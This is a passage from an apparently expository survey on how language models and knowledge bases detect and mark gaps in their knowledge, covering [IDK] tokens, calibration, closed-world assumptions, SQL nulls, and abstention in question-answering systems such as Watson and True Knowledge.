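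Tossing each coin twice cannot always distinguish two bags with different mixes of coins. In one bag, half the coins are fair, a quarter have two heads and a quarter have two tails. In the other, half the coins favour heads and half favour tails, and each lands on its favoured side about 85 percent of the time. Two tosses of a coin from either bag agree 75 percent of the time. Four tosses all agree about 56 percent of the time with the first bag and 53 percent with the second, so longer runs can distinguish them.

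Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extend the idea to any number of answers per question. Their predictors output a mixture of possible distributions, like the description of the first bag. If a predictor is higher-order calibrated, its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty matches the real average across all cases that receive the same prediction. This guarantee is only about the average, so it does not show whether a particular coin from the bag is fair.

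Both methods need several independent answers to the same question. Researchers can ask several people to label one image, but a birthday may be recorded in only one obituary, and ten websites that copied that obituary would not add independent evidence. A model might still learn from better-documented people that birthdays do not change. Adding an answer to the prompt of an existing model is a less reliable test, because a model that repeats whatever it has just read would seem ignorant about everything.

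Another method uses a larger model in place of repeated answers. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict where a larger model would be more confident about the next token. If the larger model is confident, the smaller model's uncertainty probably comes at least partly from ignorance. The probes were accurate and also worked on kinds of text not in their training data. This suggests that a model can contain information about the source of its uncertainty that its output probabilities do not show. However, if both models lack a fact, the method attributes the uncertainty to chance.

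### A token for "I don't know"

The most direct reply is to add "I don't know" to the model's possible outputs. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, gave existing language models a new token for this purpose, [IDK], and continued training them on ordinary text, without labels showing which facts the models knew.

In ordinary training, the whole target is the token that actually comes next. Cohen and colleagues move part of the target to [IDK] when the model's favourite token is wrong. The share they move is

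λ = ½ × (1 − probability of the correct token / probability of the favourite token).

Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of", and the model gives 50 percent to "Germany" and 20 percent to "France". Then λ is ½ × (1 − 0.2/0.5), or 0.3, so the new target is 70 percent "France" and 30 percent [IDK]. If "France" already has the highest probability, λ is zero, and an additional penalty discourages the model from giving [IDK] any probability. The factor of one half ensures that [IDK] never has a higher target probability than the correct token.

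The table shows results for Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on two sets of factual questions rewritten as incomplete sentences. Cohen and colleagues report precision (attempted accuracy) and recall (accuracy), which together determine coverage.

| Test and method | Coverage | Attempted accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: original model | 100% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| TriviaQA: confidence threshold | 58% | 70.4% | 41.1% |
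| TriviaQA: agreement among samples | 77% | 68.5% | 52.5% |
| TriviaQA: [IDK] token | 72% | 72.5% | 52.0% |
| PopQA: original model | 100% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| PopQA: confidence threshold | 32% | 64.6% | 20.6% |
| PopQA: agreement among samples | 30% | 68.7% | 20.4% |
| PopQA: [IDK] token | 26% | 78.1% | 20.5% |

On TriviaQA, the new token removed many errors without reducing accuracy. On PopQA, it removed about nine in ten wrong answers but also reduced accuracy by a sizable 15 percentage points.

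The comparison with the other two methods matters more here, because neither gives the model a new token. One abstains when the probability of the first token is too low. The other groups sampled answers by meaning, much as Nakkiran and colleagues did, and abstains unless one group contains more than half of them. This second method came within a few points of the [IDK] token on TriviaQA, though it was clearly less precise on PopQA. Much of the benefit therefore seems available from the original model's probabilities, as defenders of the first position would expect. The [IDK] token has the practical advantage of not needing several samples per question.

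The [IDK] token does not distinguish ignorance from a free choice among good answers. Suppose the training text reads "She ate a plum", and the model gives "plum" 3 percent and "sandwich" 30 percent. The formula sets λ to 0.45, even though there was no fact to know. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may make little sense for some tokens, and suggest restricting it to items such as names. When they tested the model on summaries, they ignored the [IDK] token because it was likely to appear in a long text. Summary quality fell only slightly.

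The formula also behaves oddly when the model has no information about the answer. If the model spreads probability evenly over 365 dates, the correct date is as probable as any other, so λ is zero. The training signal is strongest when the model gives a wrong token a much higher probability than the correct one.

Training can also fail. Without the limit of one half and the additional penalty, the models learned to put most of their probability on [IDK] everywhere. Even with these safeguards, training failed for the two smallest models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters. Their probabilities drifted towards an even spread over all tokens, and at the worst point the 160-million-parameter model got no predictions right.

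### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

A different argument comes from the theory of computation. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico et al., 2024) sets out to prove that some systems can avoid ever being wrong only if they are able to say "I don't know".

In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ units per second. The task is to choose durations that minimize the total time. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, the patient should have only the second treatment, for two seconds. If both rates are 1/2, every way of dividing the two seconds between the treatments is equally good.

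This is easy when the rates are written as fractions. Bastounis and colleagues also allow a rate to be described by a program that produces closer and closer approximations to it. Many programs describe the same number, so many sentences describe the same problem. They say a system reasons consistently if it always responds and if, whenever it is right on one description of a problem, it is right on every equivalent description.

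Suppose two programs have produced a thousand identical digits. The rates may be equal, or they may differ at the next digit, and then only the faster treatment is right. A system that must answer has to stop checking at some point. Bastounis and colleagues prove that every system that always answers fails on infinitely many such sentences, however much time and memory it has. They can write down a sentence that a given system fails on, using a program that contains the system's code for arithmetic. Roughly, such a program can keep the rates identical until the system has chosen a treatment, then make the other one slightly faster.

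Another system can answer every problem in the collection correctly if each problem has only one agreed wording. Only one problem, in which the rates are equal, has several right answers, so a programmer can store one of them with that problem's agreed wording. For every other problem, the system can compare the rates digit by digit until it finds the faster treatment. If it receives a different description of the equal rates, it may run forever, but it will not give a wrong answer.

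The remedy is to give the system a time limit for comparing digits. If it finds a difference before the limit, it gives the answer with a proof. Otherwise, it outputs "I don't know". With enough time, it solves every problem that has a single right answer. When the rates are equal, any division of the time would be right, but the system abstains however long it runs because it can never confirm that they are equal.

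The "I don't know" function describes this behaviour by assigning 1 to every sentence that the system will eventually answer and 0 to every sentence on which it will always abstain. A program can confirm a 1 once an answer appears, but it cannot confirm a 0 by waiting, because an answer might still come later. No program can compute the full function for this collection in finite time, so a system that never errs and solves all the single-answer problems has to stop searching at some point. Its "I don't know" means only that it has not found an answer yet.

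### Why the theorem does not settle the question for chatbots

The theorem assumes that inputs can have any length. With a fixed maximum length, the number of possible sentences is finite, and a large enough table could in principle hold a right answer to each. Bastounis and colleagues reply that a system with human-like intelligence could not have such a limit, because a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of a string of any length. But their reply is about an ideal system, and deployed models do have maximum input lengths.

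The failures that the theorem guarantees are also very long. In MATLAB, the shortest guaranteed failure is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the system's own code. Bastounis and colleagues argue that only the code that handles arithmetic counts toward this length, which would usually be small. A neural network may have no such separate part, so the failing sentence might have to contain the whole model. Bastounis and colleagues also report that ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced solved one version of the treatment problem and failed another. These examples illustrate the theorem but do not test it, since chatbots can get short arithmetic problems wrong for many other reasons.

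In another part of the theorem, Bastounis and colleagues prove that no checking program, even a randomized one, can detect the errors with probability above one half on every input. They summarize this by saying that an AI cannot be "almost sure". Forecast calibration requires much less, because it concerns averages. A system could be well calibrated on the questions it actually receives and still fail on the sentences in the theorem.

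Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, uses the paradox to argue for benchmarks that reward abstention, but does not apply it directly to language models because they may not reason consistently in the required sense. Ravikumar also distinguishes the theorem's "I don't know" from abstention at a confidence threshold, refusal under a policy and partial answers. Behavioural calibration allows some wrong answers, but the system in the theorem must never give one.

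## The case for marking gaps explicitly in a knowledge base

When a system stops searching at a time limit and outputs "I don't know", the user doesn't learn why the answer is missing. A knowledge base can record the reason. It can show whether a statement is false, nobody has entered it, or nobody has managed to establish it. People who take the third position think a trustworthy system needs such records.

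In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) list 16 abilities an AI system should have before people trust it where errors have serious consequences. One is an "accurate and realistic model of what it does/doesn't know". Another is distinguishing between failing to conclude that a statement is true and concluding that it is false. They argue that language models struggle with most of the list, and that explicit, curated knowledge could supply much of what these models lack.

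Their example is Cyc, a knowledge base that Lenat's company built over four decades. The company's staff wrote tens of millions of statements by hand in a formal logic, most of them rules of thumb such as "animals have heads". A program draws new conclusions from these statements and lists every fact and rule behind an answer, so a user can check what the answer depends on.

Lenat and Marcus explain how Cyc handles exceptions, contexts and speed, but they don't show that it has an accurate model of its own gaps. Part of their account suggests that such a model would be difficult to build. Cyc works within a time budget and suspends any problem that exceeds it. Its general-purpose theorem prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team eventually switched it off. When Cyc finds no argument for a claim, a fact may be missing or the search may have ended too early, so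 a large store of facts doesn't automatically include a record of what it lacks.

### One query, four readings

Suppose a shop keeps a knowledge base of its products' ingredients, and a customer who must avoid gluten asks which products are gluten-free. The knowledge base includes the fact that wheat, rye and barley contain gluten, and a rule that a product is gluten-free if none of its ingredients contains gluten, but some ingredients are missing from it.

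| Product | Ingredients in the store | Ingredients missing from the store |
|---|---|---|
| Rye bread | rye flour, water, salt | none |
| Rice cakes | rice, salt | none |
| Soy sauce | soybeans, water, salt | wheat |
| Lentil soup | none | lentils, onions, salt |

A program can search only the middle column. It can find the rye in the bread, but no entry in that column proves that an ingredient is absent. Its answer about whether a food is gluten-free therefore depends on how it treats missing statements.

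*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) defines the closed-world assumption, under which "the soy sauce contains wheat" counts as false if a program cannot prove it. In Reiter's example, if an airline database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, we can conclude that it does not, because an airline lists all its flights. The shop's list is less reliable. Under the same assumption, the program returns rice cakes, soy sauce and lentil soup as gluten-free, and a customer who trusts the "yes" for soy sauce may become ill.

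The open-world assumption avoids this error but makes the program much less useful. The program can still rule out the rye bread, but it returns "unknown" for the other three products. It can never return "yes", however many ingredients the staff enter, because a product could always contain another one.

A partly closed world treats some parts of the knowledge base as complete and leaves the rest open. Suppose the staff check the rice cakes and add a completeness statement, which records that the knowledge base lists every ingredient in them. The program can then conclude that the rice cakes are gluten-free, while the status of the soy sauce and the soup remains unknown.

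*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) also describes an automatic version, the partial completeness assumption. If the knowledge base has at least one entry of a given kind for a subject, the program treats those entries as the complete set. The table compares the answers to "is it gluten-free?"

| Product | Closed world | Open world | Completeness statement for rice cakes | Partial completeness assumption |
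|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rye bread | no | no | no | no |
| Rice cakes | yes | unknown | yes | yes |
| Soy sauce | **yes (false)** | unknown | unknown | **yes (false)** |
| Lentil soup | yes | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The partial completeness assumption works well for birthplaces, since a person has only one. Razniewski and colleagues report that the assumption often holds in real knowledge bases. It fails for the soy sauce because someone entered three ingredients and stopped. It also applies to every list in the same way, so the staff can't use it to mark one list as complete and another as unfinished.

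### Why databases leave out what is false

One way to avoid the trouble caused by missing statements could be to enter the false ones too. Reiter considers a small school with four teachers and three students, where the database lists who teaches whom for four of the 12 possible pairs. Under the open-world assumption, the query "who does not teach student B?" returns nobody, even though two of the teachers have no entry for B. To get the expected answer, someone would have to enter the other eight pairs as negative facts.

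In most subjects, negative facts far outnumber positive ones, so listing them all is impractical. The closed-world assumption makes such a list unnecessary, but Reiter stresses that it presumes total knowledge of the subject. If nobody knew whether a particular teacher taught a particular student, the answer under this assumption would still be "no".

Assuming that a fact is false when it cannot be proved can also produce contradictions. Suppose the store contains the statement that a gravy is thickened with either wheat flour or cornflour. The program cannot prove that the gravy contains wheat flour, so it assumes that it does not. It assumes the same about cornflour, and together the two assumptions contradict the original statement. Reiter proved that this problem cannot arise in consistent Horn databases, a large class in which no statement offers a choice between positive alternatives.

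Under the open-world assumption, the program can give alternatives as its answer. In another of Reiter's examples, everyone is in one of two cities, but the database does not show which city two of the people are in. The program can still answer that each of them is in one city or the other, which tells a user more than "unknown" would and does not require a guess.

### Nulls and three-valued logic

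Most business databases mark a missing entry with a null. Edgar F. Codd, who devised the relational model behind these databases, proposed combining nulls with a logic that has three truth values: true, false and unknown. Comparing anything with a null gives "unknown". The expression "unknown and false" is false, and "unknown or true" is true, because the missing value could not change either result. Negating "unknown" gives "unknown".

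Suppose the shop replaces its ingredient lists with a single gluten column. The entry is "yes" for rye bread, "no" for rice cakes, and null for soy sauce and lentil soup. In SQL, the standard query language, a programmer could write:

```sql
SELECT name FROM products WHERE gluten = 'no';
```

This returns only the rice cakes, because SQL keeps a row only if the condition is true. Another programmer might instead look for everything that is not on the list of products with gluten:

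```sql
SELECT name FROM products
WHERE name NOT IN
  (SELECT name FROM products WHERE gluten = 'yes');
```

The inner query returns only the rye bread. For soy sauce, the comparison with "yes" gives "unknown", so SQL drops the row. The outer query then returns every product that the inner query did not return, including soy sauce. Each step follows the rules of three-valued logic, but dropping the unknown rows removes the difference between "unknown" and "false". The query therefore gives the same dangerous "yes" as under the closed-world assumption, even though the staff had marked the gap.

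Nulls can also make a query omit rows that must satisfy its condition. A query for products where gluten is "yes" or is not "yes" should return all four, but it omits the soy sauce and the soup. SQL evaluates each half of the condition separately, gets "unknown" for both, and cannot use the fact that one of them must be true.

### Recording why an entry is missing

A null does not show why a value is missing. Wikidata provides two special values that do. An editor enters "unknown value" when something exists but nobody can identify it, such as a medieval merchant's date of death. "No value" means that there is nothing to identify, as with the spouse of a queen who never married. If an editor enters neither, the entry is absent.

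These distinctions lead to different replies. Someone who asks for the queen's husband should learn that she had none. For the merchant, "unknown value" records that a death occurred but its date isn't known, and searching for the date may be pointless if historians have already tried. If the entry is absent, the answer may be easy to find in an encyclopedia.

An editor could also record negative facts, such as that Stephen Hawking did not win the Nobel Prize in Physics, an example from Razniewski and colleagues. Because the number of negative facts is practically endless, they suggest storing only notable ones. A negative fact can be useful even when the rest of the record is empty. If a laboratory tests the lentil soup and finds no gluten, the shop can record that result without knowing any of the ingredients.

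Completeness statements can replace many negative facts at once. Razniewski and colleagues define them by comparing the actual store, K, with an ideal store, Kⁱ, that contains every true statement on the subject. Let σ be a selection, such as all statements about whom Marie Curie advised. The store is complete for that selection if

σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ).

If the knowledge base lists eight people whom Curie advised and the list is complete, a program can infer that she did not advise anyone else, such as Louis de Broglie.

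Sometimes people know how many entries there should be without knowing what they are. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of a knowledge base that lists two of Curie's awards, together with a statement that she received 37. Its recall for her awards, the share of them that it lists, is 2/37, or about 5 percent. The count shows that 35 awards are missing but not which ones.

Marking a list as complete requires a clear idea of what belongs on it. It is hard to say, for example, whether Albert Einstein's hobbies included going for walks as well as playing the violin. Razniewski and colleagues therefore limit completeness to well-defined questions, such as which countries belong to the United Nations. A correct statement that a list is complete can also become outdated. If the maker of the rice cakes adds barley malt, the old ingredient list is no longer complete, and the program will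 return a false "yes" until someone withdraws the statement.

### Asking about the store itself

A store can also answer questions about its own contents, such as "Does the store contain enough to settle whether the soup contains wheat?" The correct answer is always "yes" or "no", even when the answer to "Does the soup contain wheat?" is unknown. *The Interaction with Incomplete Knowledge Bases* (Levesque, 1981) treats such questions formally.

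Logicians often write K before a statement to mean that the store's contents imply it. For "the soup contains wheat", which we can call W, there are three possibilities when the store is consistent:

- K(W): the store implies that the soup contains wheat.
- K(not W): the store implies that it does not.
- Neither: the store has a gap.

The staff could use this notation to find and check every product for which neither K(W) nor K(not W) holds. In SQL, they could search the gluten column for nulls, but K also covers conclusions that nobody entered directly. For instance, a query using K would leave out the rice cakes, because their ingredient list and the statement that it is complete together settle the question.

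K describes what follows from the store, which may differ from what is true. If someone enters the wrong ingredients for the soup and marks the list as complete, the gap no longer appears in the search results. Checking whether something follows can also take too long in an expressive logic, which raises the problem of Cyc's time limits again.

### Inferring an answer from a gap

People rarely have an explicit statement that their knowledge is complete, yet they often answer "no" because they have never heard of something. In *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975) studied the strategies people use to do this and built some of them into SCHOLAR, a program that taught geography through conversation.

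Collins and colleagues distinguished closed worlds, such as a catalogue of lunar rocks, from open worlds, such as geography. If the catalogue lists no basaltic rocks, it is sensible to answer "no" when asked whether any were brought back from the Moon, but if a database lists no volcanoes in the United States, "I don't know" may be a better answer than "no". Open worlds also contain closed sets, such as the US states. Because closed sets are rare, they proposed marking those rather than the open ones, much as completeness statements do.

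The program SCHOLAR had a list of Argentina's northern neighbours, Paraguay and Bolivia, that was marked as complete, so it could answer "no" when asked whether Uruguay was one of them. It had no such basis for ruling out that São Paulo was a port, so when a user asked, it replied that it didn't know, but that São Paulo was a city.

When SCHOLAR had only one value stored, it treated that value as the only one. It answered "no" to whether Portuguese was the language of Uruguay, because Spanish was the only language stored. People in the study reasoned the same way, sometimes wrongly. One said that Philadelphia was not in New Jersey because it was in Pennsylvania. Collins and colleagues point out that there is also a Philadelphia in Mississippi, and there may well be one in New Jersey.

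If these strategies failed, SCHOLAR could try a "lack-of-knowledge inference". Suppose a user asked whether Guyana produced rubber. The program compared how much it had stored about Guyana's farming with how prominent rubber was in its entries for Peru and Colombia. The more it had stored about Guyana, and the more prominent rubber was elsewhere, the more likely SCHOLAR was to have an entry for Guyanese rubber if the country produced any, so a missing entry counted as evidence that it didn't.

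Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, tested whether people treat a failure to remember an event as evidence that it did not happen. Fourteen students read short stories and rated how likely it was that an event had happened, such as a niece having seen a robin, on a scale from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). The average rating was 1.26 when students had no information about the person's memory, and −0.78 when they learned that the person could not remember the event.

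The students drew a stronger conclusion when the person was an expert (an average of −1.46) than when the person was a novice (−0.10). The drop was also larger for memorable events (from 2.39 to −0.97) than for less memorable ones (from 0.12 to −0.59). The experiment shows how people reason from missing memories, but not how often they are right, since the stories were invented.

A short calculation shows when the inference is reliable. Suppose 200 of a shop's 1,000 products contain wheat, and the store records the wheat in 180 of them. That leaves 820 products with no entry for wheat, of which 20 contain it, so the chance that such a product contains wheat is about 2.4 percent. If the store recorded the wheat in only 100 products, the chance would be 100 in 900, or about 11 percent. In general, if p is the share of statements that are true and r is the store's recall, the chance that a missing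 statement is true is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

This assumes that the store has no false entries and is equally thorough about all products. A missing entry is stronger evidence when the store has high recall, as it is for Gentner and Collins's expert. The calculation can turn a gap into a probability only if someone has estimated p and r.

### How working systems decline

True Knowledge, a commercial question-answering service, shows where a curated system can run into a gap. It translated English questions into queries and ran them on a store of 240 million facts about 8 million entities (Tunstall-Pedoe, 2010).

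To answer "What is the capital of France?", the program first searched about 1,200 templates for common forms of question and found one that separated "is the capital of" from "France". It then matched these phrases to entries in the store. "France" could mean the country or its national football team, as in "Who is the captain of France?", but the store recorded that only governed areas have capitals. The program therefore discarded the football team, ran the remaining query and returned the answer.

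The process could fail at three points, and each failure calls for a different reply.

| Failure | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Not understood: the program cannot form a query | "How do I remove the battery from my iPhone?" | A new template, or an answer that an editor writes in advance |
| No such entity: a name matches nothing in the store | The height of a local violinist who has no entry | An entry for the violinist, or a corrected spelling |
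| No such fact: the query runs but finds nothing | "How tall is Adrianne Palicki?" | The missing height |

When asked about Palicki, an actor, True Knowledge showed that it had understood the question but did not have the answer, and gave the user a link for adding her height. Users supplied fewer than one in a thousand of the stored facts, but more than 10 percent of the answers used at least one user-supplied fact. Marking gaps precisely seems to have helped users add facts that other people needed.

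A "no such entity" result is harder to interpret. The person may not exist, the user may have misspelled the name, or nobody may have added an entry. A database could reject the invented microbes that many language models classified, but only if it listed every real species. Otherwise, a missing name could belong to either an invented microbe or a newly discovered one.

Tunstall-Pedoe, who founded the company, told VentureBeat, "Because we understand the question, we know when we can't answer it." This is reasonable for a missing height, provided that the program has translated the question correctly, but less convincing for questions about whole sets. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of asking which astronomer discovered the most planets. If the store lacks the right astronomer, the query returns someone else, so none of the three failures occurs. The program would need a completeness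 statement to detect the problem.

Declining also limits how much a system can answer. Tunstall-Pedoe estimated that True Knowledge answered about 17 percent of everyday questions whose answers someone could reasonably find online. Adding facts would be enough to answer a further 36 percent, and adding templates or inference rules would cover roughly 20 percent more. These figures are rough, since the company built its test set from several sources and "some guesswork". They measure coverage and do not show how many of the answers were right.

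Wolfram|Alpha, another service that answers questions from curated data, worked differently. According to Tunstall-Pedoe, whose company competed with it, it kept its data in many separate tables and relied on about 6 million lines of code. Its staff curated all data before adding it, whereas True Knowledge took much of its data from websites and users and checked it automatically. Wolfram|Alpha also matched the main words of a question without fully parsing the sentence.

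That last difference could make it harder to tell when the program has not understood a question. If a user asks which countries have never hosted the Olympics, a program that matches only "countries" and "Olympics" could ignore "never" and list the hosts. Careful curation would not prevent this, because every fact on the list could be correct. True Knowledge tried to account for every word in the question, so an unfamiliar word was more likely to stop it from answering.

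### Watson's threshold

IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could decline to answer. Contestants on the show compete to press a buzzer and lose money for a wrong answer, so it can be better to stay silent. Watson searched large collections of text for possible answers and scored each one on the evidence for it. Its developers trained the scoring on about 25,000 old clues with known answers. The program converted the best score into an estimated probability of being right and pressed the buzzer only if this exceeded a threshold. Another part of the program set the threshold according to the state of the game.

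Watson's approach is close to behavioural calibration. It did not need an entry marked "unknown", because it stayed silent when its answer had a low probability of being correct. Whether the same answer was worth giving could also depend on the point in the game, which a fixed "unknown" would not allow for.

The Computing Community Consortium (2011) reports figures from a talk by David Ferrucci, who led the project. Ken Jennings, a record-breaking champion, won the chance to answer 62 percent of the clues during his winning streak and got 92 percent of those right. The system IBM started with in 2007 leveled off at 14 percent accuracy.

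A better threshold alone could not have closed that gap. Suppose the early system was right on 14 percent of clues when it answered all of them. If it had attempted as many clues as Jennings, at most 14/62, or 23 percent, of its answers could have been right, even if its confidence scores had perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. With useless scores, it would have stayed at 14 percent whatever the threshold. Even with perfect scores, it could have reached 92 percent only by attempting no more than about 15 percent of the clues. IBM therefore had to improve the answers as well as the confidence scores, and by late 2010 Watson consistently performed in the range of human winners.

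Outside a quiz show, answering a small share of questions accurately may not be enough. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues note in *Building Watson* (2010) that for businesses, finding all the relevant material can matter as much as avoiding wrong answers. A doctor who needs every known interaction of a drug may be better off with a long list that includes some doubtful entries than with a short, reliable one.

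### What a flag leaves out

Watson's confidence was a number, so its developers could check its calibration by comparing it with results. "Unknown", "no value" and "complete" are categories. A completeness statement is sound if the list is complete, but it has no probability to compare with a success rate. As with the store of birthplaces, we can't measure its forecast calibration without adding one.

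Curated rules have the same problem. Most of Cyc's statements are true only by default, so its conclusions are strong arguments rather than proofs. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, who lives in Vitoria, Spain. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, so Cyc uses the more specific argument and concludes that Fred speaks Basque. This is sensible, but it does not show whether such a conclusion is right 55 or 95 percent of the time.

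Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of reasoning are especially prone to error. If a conclusion depends on six rules, each with an independent 95 percent chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is about 74 percent. Someone could use a list of the rules to find the weak step, but could calculate the overall chance only if somebody had measured how often each rule holds.

Defenders of explicit gaps can add such measurements. Suppose the shop sends a laboratory 200 products that its store marks as gluten-free, and 196 contain no gluten. The program can then attach 98 percent confidence to these answers, and the staff can check whether that figure is calibrated on later products. But if every answer gets the same 98 percent, the confidence has no discrimination, and the customer can't tell which products are riskier.

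The staff could divide the results by supplier. Perhaps all 100 of the shop's own products passed, compared with 96 of 100 imported ones. Assigning 100 percent confidence to the shop's own products and 96 percent to the imported ones would raise the AUROC on this sample from 0.50 to 0.76. The customer could then decide that 96 percent is too low and buy only the shop's own products. These rates apply only while recipes and suppliers stay similar to those the laboratory tested, and 100 passes are too few to rule out an occasional failure.

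## Whether systems built on stored knowledge notice their gaps

Large knowledge bases are rarely checked against independent results, and they usually contain no record of what they lack. Nickel, Murphy and colleagues (2015), in *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, report that 71 percent of the people in Freebase, a public knowledge base that volunteers helped to build, had no birthplace recorded. Freebase's schema, which sets out the entries each kind of thing should have, made a birthplace mandatory. An estimated 99 percent of the facts that Freebase did contain were correct.

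A missing birthplace is unusually easy to detect. Everyone was born somewhere, so a program can treat any person's entry without a birthplace as incomplete. It can't do the same for spouses or prizes, because a blank may mean that the person has none.

A system that answers questions from such a store can overlook a gap in three ways:

- **Unmarked gap:** nothing in the store distinguishes a missing fact from a false one.
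- **Wrong mark:** someone has marked a list as complete when it is not, or as incomplete when it is.
- **Ignored mark:** the store gives the right signal, but the program that turns its contents into a reply answers anyway.

Adding marks to a knowledge base helps only with gaps that aren't already marked. Most of the evidence below concerns what happens between the knowledge base and the user, where a correct mark can get lost.

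### Estimating what is missing

The size of a knowledge base doesn't show how complete it is. In 2015, according to Nickel and colleagues, Wikidata had 18 million entities and 66 million facts, an average of fewer than four facts per entity. By 2023 it had over 100 million items, but nobody has a list of everything it should contain.

According to Razniewski and colleagues, facts may be missing from a knowledge base because the sources lack them, the documents are hard to reach, or the volunteers run out of time. Programs that extract facts from text also overlook many. The best found only 75 percent of the relations in a popular test.

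The simplest way to estimate how much is missing from a knowledge base is to compare it with a known total. If an article gives the number of people who have won the Nobel Prize in Physics as 218 and the knowledge base lists 210, eight are missing. This works only if both counts cover the same thing at the same date. Editors can also look for unusual blanks. Most laureates have a degree, so a laureate's entry that lists no university is probably incomplete.

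Another method estimates how complete a list is by comparing it with a second list, much as biologists estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose one editor lists 60 sculptors in a city, another lists 50, and 30 names are on both lists. The first list then includes 60 percent of the names on the second. If the editors worked independently, the first list probably contains about 60 percent of all the sculptors in the city, which makes the total about 100. But if both editors copied names from the same museum catalogue, they might share 45 names. The same calculation would then give a total of only about 67, and the first list would appear to be 90 percent complete. An editor who relied on that estimate could wrongly mark the list as nearly complete.

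Each of these methods depends on an assumption that researchers cannot confirm from the stored data. They can test an estimate only on subjects that already have a complete list, where people need the estimate least.

### When a program translates the question

True Knowledge translated questions with templates. Many later systems use a learned parser, a model trained on examples to turn a question into a formal query. *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?* (Patidar, Faldu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such parsers detect gaps in the stored knowledge.

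GrailQAbility is a benchmark of about 50,500 questions built from GrailQA, a large set of questions that Freebase can answer. Parts of Freebase were deleted until a third of the questions had no answer left. Whole types of things were deleted first, then relations, then entities, then single facts. Obscure items were more likely to be deleted, because real knowledge bases are more likely to lack them. A question with several answers became unanswerable only when all of them were gone.

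The right response depends on what is missing. If the store lacks the fact that a researcher works at Stanford, the parser should still write the correct query, which will return nothing. If the store lacks the relation "works at", no correct query exists, and the parser should report that. The table shows results for TIARA, the best of the three parsers in the study. The last column scores only the final answer, so returning nothing counts as correct regardless of how the parser reached that result.

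| Version of TIARA | Answerable: correct query | Unanswerable: correct query or report | Unanswerable: correctly returned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on answerable questions | 79.2% | 9.0% | 59.0% |
| With confidence thresholds | 74.1% | 41.8% | 70.8% |
| Also trained on unanswerable questions | 78.3% | 52.3% | 86.8% |
| Both changes | 74.0% | 69.8% | 91.3% |

With ordinary training, TIARA answered about four in ten unanswerable questions. With both changes, this fell to about one in ten, but performance on answerable questions also fell by five percentage points.

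The difference between the last two columns shows that the parser often returned nothing for the wrong reason. For instance, after the researchers deleted the relation for frequency, ReTraCk, another of the parsers, used the relation for rated voltage to look for power plugs that can handle more than 50 hertz. A query like this may return nothing, which looks like a correct abstention, or it may return a long list. After another deletion, a question about which football leagues belonged to the same league system as the Highland Football League became a query for leagues that play the same sport, which returned 152 results instead of the seven correct answers.

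In making these substitutions, the parser ignored a marked gap, because it could have checked the schema and found that the relation did not exist. An empty result is a weaker sign of a gap, but some parsers ignore that too. *RetinaQA* (2024), which presents a later parser for both answerable and unanswerable questions, notes that the older parsers assumed every question had an answer. If a query returned nothing, they tried the next-best query. The researchers had to remove this rule before they could test the older parsers on GrailQAbility.

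How a parser handles failed queries also matters. In the original study, ReTraCk returned an empty query when its attempts failed, while the parser RnG-KBQA used its highest-ranked query or one from a similar training question. With ordinary training, ReTraCk responded correctly to 27 percent of the unanswerable questions and RnG-KBQA to 6 percent, although RnG-KBQA was better on answerable ones.

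Thresholds, which work much like Watson's, helped with some kinds of gap but not others. After TIARA was trained on unanswerable questions, adding thresholds raised its score for missing relations from 41 to 77 percent but lowered it for missing facts from 64 to 53 percent. When a fact is missing, the correct query may get a low score, and the threshold then removes it. The user still sees "no answer", but without that query, a system like True Knowledge could no longer tell them which fact to add.

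Even the best version of TIARA handled only 62 percent of unanswerable questions correctly when similar gaps had not appeared in training, compared with 79 percent when they had. The benchmark leaves out questions with false premises, such as which European university someone works at when the person works in America. Patidar and colleagues consider their task harder than the equivalent one for SQL databases, where earlier work dealt with columns missing from single tables. Their figures measure abstention, not whether the parsers' scores are well calibrated as forecasts.

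### When a language model reads what a search finds

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and a language model writes the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) explains that the passages can come from web pages, private documents or knowledge graphs. A knowledge base returns nothing when it has no match, but a search index nearly always returns something, so the language model has to detect when the passages do not contain the answer.

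*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models notice gaps in the context they are given. It calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because he might live in Paris, Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a context that gives the wrong birthplace is still sufficient, and the label can't protect users from errors in the store.

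The researchers labelled 115 difficult combinations of question and context by hand. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched 93 percent of these labels. It did not need the correct answers to do this, so a working system could use it to mark gaps as questions arrive.

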